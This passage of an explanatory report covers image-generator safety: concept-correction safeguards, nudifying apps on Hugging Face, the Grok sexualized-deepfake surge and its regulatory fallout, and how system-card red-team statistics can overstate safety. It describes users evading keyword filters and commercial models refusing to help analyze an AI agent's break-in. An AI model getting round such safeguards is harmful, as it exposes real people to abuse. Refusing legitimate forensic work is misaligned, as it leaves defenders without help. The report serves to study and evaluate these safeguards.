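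numbers used = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

The value of γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the word's score. An on-off rule would leave one borderline word untouched and erase another that scored slightly higher. Smooth mixing avoids that jump, but the developer still has to choose a strength, and stronger settings can remove more of what the user legitimately asked for.

The third stage is the detector that inspects the half-finished picture. Because that picture is still compressed, the Alibaba team first trained the detector to imitate a network that processes ordinary images, then trained it to recognize unsafe ones. The detector can catch unsafe images when the first stage wrongly grades a prompt as harmless.

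The team based its RevGen prompts on real pictures instead of asking a language model to invent them. On four of the five generators, RevGen's pornographic prompts produced pornographic pictures more often than any of five older test sets, two of which consist of prompts optimized to defeat earlier models. InGuard therefore reached its high safety rate on fairly demanding prompts. It also added about 3.7 times fewer parameters than the conventional pair of filters.

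But the test covers only pictures made from text, not from uploaded photographs, and it has no category for a real person's likeness. So a high score doesn't show that InGuard would protect someone whose photograph a stranger wants to alter.

### CALM's category-specific corrections

Park and colleagues chose a similar design because they found that different kinds of unsafe phrases have little in common. A safeguard that deletes the same "unsafe" directions from every prompt therefore either misses whole categories of unsafe phrases or damages harmless ones.

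Their system, CALM, works with matched pairs of phrases, one unsafe and one harmless. A pair might match an assault with a friendly meeting of the same two people. For each pair, CALM calculates:

margin = similarity of prompt to unsafe phrase − similarity of prompt to harmless phrase

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrase than to the harmless one. CALM combines the margins within each category, such as violence or self-harm, and acts only on the few categories with the highest positive scores. If none is positive, it leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the offending words just far enough to reach the harmless side. While the model generates the image, CALM also subtracts the part of the text's influence that points in an unsafe direction.

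In one comparison, three kinds of correction could each alter 16 directions. Deleting a shared unsafe region did the most damage to harmless phrases. Moving phrases toward harmless counterparts did less, and moving them only in the categories that a prompt triggered did the least. So the benefit comes partly from moving phrases toward suitable targets and partly from leaving most phrases alone.

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, using prompts from the I2P and ViSU collections and others written to defeat safeguards. CALM strongly reduced unsafe pictures across several kinds of harm while largely preserving the model's response to ordinary prompts. It also reduced them on four newer generators, including FLUX.1 and OmniGen2. A language model wrote the phrase pairs before the tests, and the researchers didn't adjust them to the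 test prompts, which makes the result more credible. But someone still has to think of each category of harm in advance, because CALM only corrects for harms that have phrase pairs.

### Once the weights are public

A company that runs its own service can update InGuard or CALM without retraining the generator. But someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out, as they could with an outer filter.

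The effects of data selection and concept removal remain when the weights are copied, but further training can add content that was left out or restore content that was removed. Careful data selection probably lasts longer, because the model has to learn the missing content from scratch rather than recover something partly intact. This is a weak obstacle for sexual images, which are easy to find online.

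People already modify models this way on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict particular people on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts all kinds of AI models. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* page, 96% of them targeted women. Ding and Suresh (2025) describe open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let non-technical people make a sexual image of someone within minutes.

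A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can switch off its own online service, but not the copies on other people's computers. Even removing models from a major site may only move them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that after Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

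### The investigation of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models. It also hosts 1.5 million Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model in the browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin investigated these apps for the European nonprofit AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026).

They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked prompts or uploads. Most of the few checks used Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, which agreed with people less often than the other two checkers that Leng and colleagues tested.

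Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves couldn't produce the pictures. The investigators therefore tested the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each, in plain words, to undress an AI-generated woman. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Nine popular models are too few to estimate what share of models across the whole site would comply, but these are the ones a visitor is likely to find first.

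For the last part, the team published image-editing Spaces of its own that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions:

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualizing the person in the upload | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
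| Showing a recognizable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualize. An AI model sorted the requests, and the investigators checked only a sample of its work. They also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content, but it is hard to establish a lower bound from a few new apps observed for one week. The figure also doesn't describe image editing in general. Harmful requests probably make up a larger share of those sent to unfiltered apps, because people whose requests ChatGPT refuses have a reason to look elsewhere, while people who want to remove a background can use ChatGPT.

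Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. The company didn't answer WIRED's questions before the magazine's first report, although some pages promoting nudifying services disappeared after WIRED contacted it. Its later reply appears in a July 30 letter to the company from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

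Bouchaud had told WIRED the opposite, that Hugging Face could easily filter inputs and outputs. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that the investigators want central filters on both. Each Space runs its author's own code, so a single filter that works for all of them may well be hard to build. But platforms can also test the apps, and on August 5 AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face could use such a test to suspend an app until its author adds a filter, without reading every request. This would close the easiest route for people with no technical skill, though people could still download the models.

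### The case for publishing weights

Defenders of open weights point first to research and education. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Hugging Face (2024) described its platform as a place for open science that makes it easier for people of all backgrounds to contribute to AI. Open weights also help safety research, since InGuard and CALM both depend on reading a generator's internal numbers, which outsiders can do only when they have the weights. Likewise, Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, while most companies' training sets are closed to such checks.

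The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed further benefits of open-weight models in a July 2024 report. These models spread control of AI beyond a few large companies and let people use a model without sending private data to anyone else. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being.

Open models can also do legitimate work that commercial ones refuse. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to use leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, but they refused. It used a Chinese open-source model instead, according to *Piraté par un agent IA, Hugging Face a dû se défendre* (Bada, 2026).

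These benefits don't apply equally to every model. Analyzing a break-in requires a language model, so it is no reason to publish a photo editor that undresses people on request. Research and privacy are better arguments for open image generators, but a developer can serve both with a model trained on carefully selected data. The remaining disagreement is about how much protection that selection provides. It can stop people who use the model as released, but not the much smaller number who are willing to train it further.

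## What happened when Grok's photo editing reached millions of people?

People have to look for the unfiltered apps on Hugging Face, but Grok put similar photo editing in front of everyone on X, which has the same owner. In early January 2026, Grok's account on X posted almost half a million images a day. Most people who misused the tool seem to have asked in plain words for a sexualized picture of a real person, and they usually got one. The failure therefore came mainly from product decisions and missing safeguards, and only in small part from users bypassing safeguards.

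### Sixteen months of additions

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X. The resulting report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes how the feature grew. Grok began generating images in August 2024 with another company's model, and xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. In March 2025, xAI extended image generation to the @Grok account, which people can address in public conversations on X. About a month later, the account could also edit pictures. Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photograph with an editing instruction, and the altered picture would appear in the same thread.

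In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly undress women in pictures on X, replacing their clothes with bikinis or lingerie. The editing feature stayed, and in July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model with a "spicy mode" for adult content. The model was better at preserving the face of the person in the original picture. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button opened xAI's website, where users could alter the picture and then post the result on X.

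X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that they learned on December 28 that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and that they started a crisis protocol the same day. The @Grok account also posted an apology that day for a sexualized picture of two young girls. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The account posted all 4.4 million after the companies say they started the crisis protocol. On January 6, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

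X's first visible restriction came on January 8 or 9, depending on the source, when it let only paying subscribers get pictures from @Grok. This greatly reduced the number of images, but users who didn't pay could still use the "Edit Image" button and Grok's separate app and website. On January 14, X announced a broader block. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X stopped users everywhere from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, but stopped them from generating new pictures of that kind only where such pictures are illegal.

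### How many images, and of whom?

Three organizations counted the pictures that @Grok posted publicly. AI Forensics published the first count on January 5, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and updated it two weeks later in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated the total from a random sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images in that sample were sexualized, and 101 appeared to show children.

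| Source | Sample and period | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | Share showing people in minimal attire; an AI model estimated ages | 53% minimal attire; 2% appeared 18 or younger | Minimal attire isn't always sexual, and ages are estimates |
| AI Forensics, update | Images from January 13 and 14 | Share showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% | Says nothing about Grok's app and website |
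| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, January 1 to 7, applied to 4.4 million | Two AI models; people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualized images of women | Leaves out men and can't show consent |
| CCDH | 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, December 29 to January 8 | AI tool, then scaled up | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualized; about 23,000 of children | Counts swimwear and ignores what users asked for |

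The 1.8 million and 3 million estimates are compatible. Conger and colleagues made a deliberately cautious estimate that covered nine days and counted only images of women. CCDH covered eleven days and counted images of men, women and children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition of a sexualized image included any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes.

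Most of the first AI Forensics sample comes from before the surge, when the account was posting about 35,000 images a day. More than half of the pictures in that sample showed people in minimal attire. Once the account was posting about 490,000 images a day, the sexualized share was 41% and 65% in the other two counts. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the surge seems to have multiplied these pictures without greatly changing what people asked for.

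CCDH's 65% estimate has a sampling error of about one percentage point because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 82 to 123, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000 pictures. Any mistakes the AI tool made about age or content would add to this uncertainty.

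Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. The data don't fully support this claim, because the figure is an estimate and the true number could be higher or lower. It also includes images of children in swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, though that doesn't make the rest less serious. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on January 15, and that images stayed available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

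None of these counts measures how many real people were victims. CCDH didn't examine the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real women with pictures of invented ones, and a few people may have edited their own photographs. Conger and colleagues compare the scale with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. @Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualized images of women in nine days as the forum had videos, though videos and still pictures aren't equivalent and many of Grok's pictures were less explicit.

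### Plain requests were usually enough

The best evidence of how easily Grok complied comes from a Reuters test, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Six men and three women on the Reuters staff, in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit.

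Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A filter normally lacks information about consent, but in these cases the reporters had supplied it.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. Competing companies therefore already had safeguards that could recognize such requests. The test was small and the reporters chose the requests, so Grok's compliance with 45 of 55 doesn't show how often it complied with users' requests in general. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled those.

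In ten minutes on January 2, Reuters counted 102 public attempts by X users to have Grok edit photos of women to put them in bikinis. A company that has decided to refuse such requests can easily recognize them.

X Corp. and xAI gave the Commissioner a different account, in which "adversarial users" deliberately got around the safeguards by using words that seemed innocent. Some users did, but nobody has published a figure for how many. This account also can't explain the Reuters results, since the reporters stated outright that the subject did not consent. xAI said its filters include classifiers that check for particular keywords, and these can miss a differently worded request even when the user isn't trying to evade them.

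*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests to put people from photographs in revealing clothes. xAI's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but a picture of a colleague in a bikini may not have counted as one. If so, the filter allowed many of the pictures because they were within the limit it was enforcing. As in the hijab test, that limit left the subjects unprotected. X did not change it until January 14.

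### Why fixing X left the app and website open

People could reach Grok's image tools in three ways. The @Grok account, which xAI runs, posts images publicly. X Corp provides "Grok on X", a private chat function inside the social network. xAI also runs a standalone app and website, where results stay private unless the user shares a link. A company that adds filters or account limits to one of these services has to add them to the others separately.

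The companies say they stopped @Grok from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on January 8 and applied the same measures to the other two services on January 14. The AI Forensics update supports the earlier date. The share of pictures showing minimal attire was already below 10% on January 13 and 14. The subscription limit alone would not explain the low share, because it reduces the number of pictures without necessarily changing their content.

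Evidence from outside the companies doesn't support the second half of their account. On January 19, AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The nonprofit found that people could avoid the restrictions on X by using Grok's website, which would also produce full nudity. Standalone conversations are private, so the sample probably consists of ones that users had shared. It therefore shows what the service could still do, but not how often people used it that way. On January 22, Conger and colleagues also wrote that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website.

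Grok refused when Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked for a sexual image on January 20, saying it could no longer reliably make such pictures, but one refusal is weak evidence of a change. When the Reuters reporters tested Grok again on January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% two weeks before. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times across both rounds. The other times it did not comply, it gave an error message, no answer or a picture of somebody else.

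Under the new rule, even the @Grok account still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, though it largely ignored requests for bikinis, according to Conger and colleagues. Apple and Google kept the standalone app in their stores, although both companies prohibit such apps and had removed similar ones from other developers.

More changes followed during the spring. xAI told the Commissioner that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting minors, and that it had closed the standalone service's Imagine tab to non-paying users. X Corp. reported that the January measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the total. xAI had no reliable method for counting the harmful pictures the standalone service had made, so it could not estimate their number or know whether its safeguards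 worked. In June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

### What X and xAI had assessed before release

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyze and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under this law. Vergnolle, who reviewed them for a forthcoming study, found that none mentioned Grok. The reports treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting minors' access to the platform. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

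Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its report because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. X could answer that a social network's report need not cover a chatbot made by a separate company. That defense is weak for @Grok, whose pictures appeared directly in conversations on X, and somewhat stronger for the standalone app. If platforms can decide which connected services to leave out, their reports may omit the features that create new risks.

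Canada's investigation examined the companies' privacy impact assessments, which set out how a product could harm people's privacy and what the company will do about it. In its general assessment of Grok, xAI had foreseen that people might use photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides the existing safeguards, its remedies included limiting how many requests someone could make without logging in, which would make it easier to identify and exclude a "bad actor". But xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and did not consider that many users might make them.

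This assumption became very important once millions of people had the tool. Blocking accounts one at a time is a reasonable response to a few determined abusers, but it works much less well when the misuse is popular and anyone using the product can see how to join in.

xAI also never assessed @Grok separately. It argued that the account involved no new processing of data and merely gave people another way to reach existing functions. The Commissioner accepted the point about data but not the conclusion, because a picture that appears in a public thread can do far more damage than one on a private screen. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the older model, but did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, more than two months after the surge.

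Grok's safety team was also small, reportedly two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in a *Washington Post* report that Vergnolle cites. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. Team size is a crude measure of safety work, since software does much of it and other staff may have contributed. Still, a team that small could hardly have tested three services, a new image model and a new editing button thoroughly before release.

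### The Canadian finding

The Commissioner published his findings on June 11, 2026. He concluded that both companies had broken PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, in two ways. They had used people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. He considered even a fake picture personal information because it appears to be about an identifiable person.

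The companies replied that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. The Commissioner rejected this because X Corp. and xAI had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. He accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a service like X, but concluded that in that case the companies needed strong safeguards against making such pictures at all. With more forethought, they could probably have offered an image editor with those safeguards at a comparable cost.

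He also judged the response too slow, because the companies took more than ten days after December 28 to introduce their main technical measures. In its updated assessment, X Corp. had cited the same incident as proof that its response protocol was effective.

The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. They agreed to regular monitoring and annual independent audits of all three Grok services, and offered quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner classed the complaint as well-founded and not resolved because the companies had described their safeguards without demonstrating that they worked. The office could not compel a suspension because current law gives it no power to issue orders (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

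### The other inquiries

The European Commission opened its investigation of X on January 26, 2026, and had not finished it when Vergnolle wrote about it on December 3. A separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect that week. The investigation's outcome could settle whether a platform may leave an integrated chatbot out of its risk reports.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 and kept it open after X announced its block. One issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). On February 3, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two weeks later, Ofcom announced an audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok on X.

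The British inquiry therefore has the same gap as X's first fixes, because it covers the social network but not the company behind the standalone app. The country's data protection regulator began separate investigations of X and xAI on February 3. Ofcom has since narrowed its case to illegal content to finish sooner, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

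Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February into whether X had complied with EU privacy law. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok, and about half concerned child sexual abuse material.

French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on January 2. The prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to an existing criminal investigation of X, and on February 3 investigators searched the company's Paris offices. They summoned Musk to a hearing on April 20. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors' office said his absence would not stop the investigation.

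California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14 and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later, ordering the companies to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. When Reuters contacted the office after running its tests, the office said the investigation was "still very much underway".

In November, after Virginia and Oregon had sued, Musk's companies again blamed "bad actors", Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*. SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when such people found ways to misuse the tool. But 404 Media had described the same kind of misuse seven months before the surge, and between that report and the surge, xAI made the faces more accurate and put an edit button on other people's photographs.

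## What do developers test before release, and what do the results show?

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. For most image generators, it is the only account outsiders have of pre-release testing. OpenAI's cards contain enough figures to show what such testing can and cannot establish.

### OpenAI's cards from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has changed its tests, and what it discloses about them, with nearly every version. The table compares the March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator with the 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, which the company released in November.

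| | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Yes, from OpenAI's own network and the data company Scale AI | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| What OpenAI tested | The filters, with and without the chat model's refusals | The prompt and image checks, separately and together | The whole system |
| Judge | Automatic grader | Consensus of ten automatic gradings | Automatic labels |
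| Harmful results that got through | 2.9% on red teamers' prompts, 2.5% on program-written ones, 6.8% on realistic ones | 0.9% (ordinary mode), 0.8% (thinking mode) | 1.09% or 1.41%, depending on the model |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.4%, 17.0% and 0.7% on the same three sets | No figure | No figure |
| Number of prompts | Given for some categories | 3,112 | No figure |

OpenAI also changed the prompts, so the falling percentages don't establish that the product became safer. In September, OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for the newer models, and its failure rate was 1.64%, compared with 0.9% for its ordinary mode in April. The rate nearly doubled even though the company had been improving its safeguards in the meantime, most likely because the new prompts were harder.

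The 2026 cards leave out false alarm rates, so readers can't tell how often the safeguards block acceptable requests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI cut unsafe results on the red teamers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate from 8.6% to 4.8% by adding the chat model's refusals, but wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

In 2025, OpenAI also tested whether its pictures of people were accurate when history or the request determined how those people should look. Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people a year earlier because they failed in this way. OpenAI found that the pictures matched the history or the request 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. The card for Images 2.5 reports no such test.

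The 2.5 card covers sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and wrongdoing. It has no separate row for sexual edits of a real person's photograph. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "other", together with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests that include an image. Sunburst, the stronger model, had a failure rate of 1.64% for this group. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from that figure how well the product protects a real person, such as a classmate, whose photograph someone uploads.

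Sunburst relies on its filters much more for sexual prompts than for political ones. The filters blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, while 10.4% ended in a safe picture and 0.52% produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. For political prompts, the filters blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% ended in a safe picture. If the filters failed, a disproportionate share of the harm would come from sexual prompts.

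OpenAI has set thresholds in advance for a few dangers. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures such as infographics, and the expert found a few accurate enough to help a novice. The company then applied the safeguards it reserves for models with high biological capability. For Images 2.5, it adapted exams written for language models by having the generator draw its answers. Both models stayed below the "high" threshold. OpenAI has no comparable threshold for sexual images of real people, and none of the three cards gives a failure rate at which it would have delayed the release.

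### Google, xAI and Black Forest Labs

Google relies partly on its own staff for testing. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for a model from February 2026, internal safety and responsibility teams took part in development, and "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" informed decisions. On the product page, Google DeepMind lists the subjects tested as content safety (including child safety) and representation. These descriptions don't include the prompts, the grading rule or the number of failures, which a reader would need to compare the results with OpenAI's. For acceptable use, the card refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3 Flash.

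Outsiders can supply some numbers. Google released Nano Banana Pro, its name for Gemini 3 Pro Image, on November 20, 2025, and Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) the same month. Within two weeks NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had asked the product to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. It illustrated all 30 (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely if the generator complied with fewer than about 90% of such requests. NewsGuard applied its own standard, though, and Google may not forbid every picture that supports a false claim.

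xAI released a new image model in August 2026, two months after the Canadian finding against it. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) lists precise editing, smart resizing and better lettering among the new features. xAI has published cards for its Grok language models, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparable one for its image models. The company with the worst public failure is therefore also the hardest to check.

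Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, released the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025. The company says outside evaluators tried to get unfinished versions of the model to produce CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, using text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several. It says it trained the model further in response and had outsiders test the final version before deciding to release it.

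Black Forest Labs' test covers the case that OpenAI's table obscures, and it examines the model itself instead of the filters around it. But the company reports the result in words rather than numbers, describing high resilience and an advantage over other leading open-weight models. The result applies only to the released version, not to retrained copies.

### What a clean result can prove

A tester who finds no failures has shown that the failure rate is probably low, and the number of tests determines how low. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the tests are independent. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

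(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a generator completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is 0.1%, because a generator with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty. A generator that fails 0.1% of the time would still fail about 1,000 times in a million similar requests.

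| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows per million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 74,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row corresponds to OpenAI's extremism results, where both Images 2.5 models had a failure rate of 0.00%. The card gives no prompt counts, but 39 is the smallest number of prompts that fits all the percentages in that category. If OpenAI used 39, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.4%. The sexual category's percentages fit 193 prompts with one failure for Sunburst, a rate of 0.52% with an upper limit of about 2.4%.

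In the 2025 card, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on 25 red-team prompts that asked the generator for instructions for illicit activities. If each result counted as a pass or a fail, the score could be 1.000 or 0.960 but nothing in between, so it must come from some averaging that the card doesn't explain. Even 25 passes out of 25 would be consistent with a failure rate of 11%.

The upper limit is a worst case that the evidence can't exclude. The true rate may be far lower, but the limit matters at large scale. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 400,000 harmful requests a week, and a failure rate of 0.1% would let 400 of them through. To rule out more than one failure a week through testing alone, the company would need more than a million tests without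 a failure.

Those tests would also have to be independent, and prompts often aren't. A program that fills 60 templates with 50 different phrases each produces 3,000 prompts. If the filter treats every version of a template alike, those prompts amount to only 60 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 5% than to 0.1%. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem with Images 2.0. Thinking mode produced so few harmful pictures that the company reran the same 3,112 prompts until it had 6,944 attempts. The repeats gave a more precise rate for those prompts but couldn't reveal a weakness that none of them tested.

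### When users stop behaving like the test

The 3/n rule also assumes that requests after release come in the same mix as requests in the test. A generator's overall failure rate is an average across kinds of request:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of requests × miss rate for that kind)

The developer chooses the shares in the test. After release, the users choose them.

Suppose a safeguard misses 0.01% of most kinds of harmful request but half of one unusual kind, which makes up one in 10,000 of the requests in the developer's collection. The overall failure rate is then about 0.015%. A developer who tests 3,000 requests drawn at random from the collection has a 64% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the developer would correctly conclude that the failure rate for this mix is probably below 0.1%. Then someone discovers the unusual kind and tells others. Once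 it makes up 10% of harmful requests, the overall failure rate is about 5%, or 50 times the 0.1% limit, even though the safeguard hasn't changed and the test result was correct for the original mix.

Persistent users deliberately send more of the kinds of request that the safeguard handles worst, and a larger random test does little to catch this. To find a rare kind of request that gets through, a tester has to search for it as those users would, but this red teaming can't provide the random sample that the 3/n rule requires.

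OpenAI tried to approximate ordinary use in its 2025 tests, and the generator surprisingly did worse on the realistic prompts than on the hostile ones. The realistic set may have contained more borderline content, or OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards against exactly what its red teamers had found, but the card doesn't establish the reason. By 2026, OpenAI was monitoring harmful results in actual use and designing its tests around them, but neither of the 2026 cards discussed here reports failure rates from actual use.

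### Scoring well on a familiar test

If the red teamers' findings did shape the 2025 safeguards, the company used red teaming as intended. But the same prompts are then a poor test of the finished safeguards, because a filter can learn to block their wording, or phrases close to it, without getting better at recognizing the harm. Published collections of unsafe prompts can also end up in a developer's training data accidentally.

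A test can understate a filter's miss rate even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tries them all on the same 200 harmful prompts. On average, a version misses four prompts. But if the versions' errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one version misses no more than one. The team picks that version and reports a miss rate of 0.5% or less, although the filter still misses 2% of harmful prompts in use.

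A fixed test set still makes versions comparable. For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran the old and new models on the same prompts and applied McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where two versions gave different results. If each version did better on about half of those prompts, the difference between them is probably due to chance. OpenAI made 20 such comparisons of unsafe pictures shown, covering nine categories and the total for each of two models. None of the differences was statistically significant, including the overall drop from 1.64% to 1.09%. The new models did draw measurably more safe pictures overall, so the filters had less to block.

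The company notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of hostile prompts and to the safeguards as configured at the time. Testing once with a second set that the developers haven't seen would show how much the results depended on their familiarity with the first.

### Checking the automatic judge

A person spending ten seconds on each picture would need more than 8,300 hours to review three million, so developers use programs to grade them. Every rate in OpenAI's cards therefore depends on the grading program's errors as well as the image generator's.

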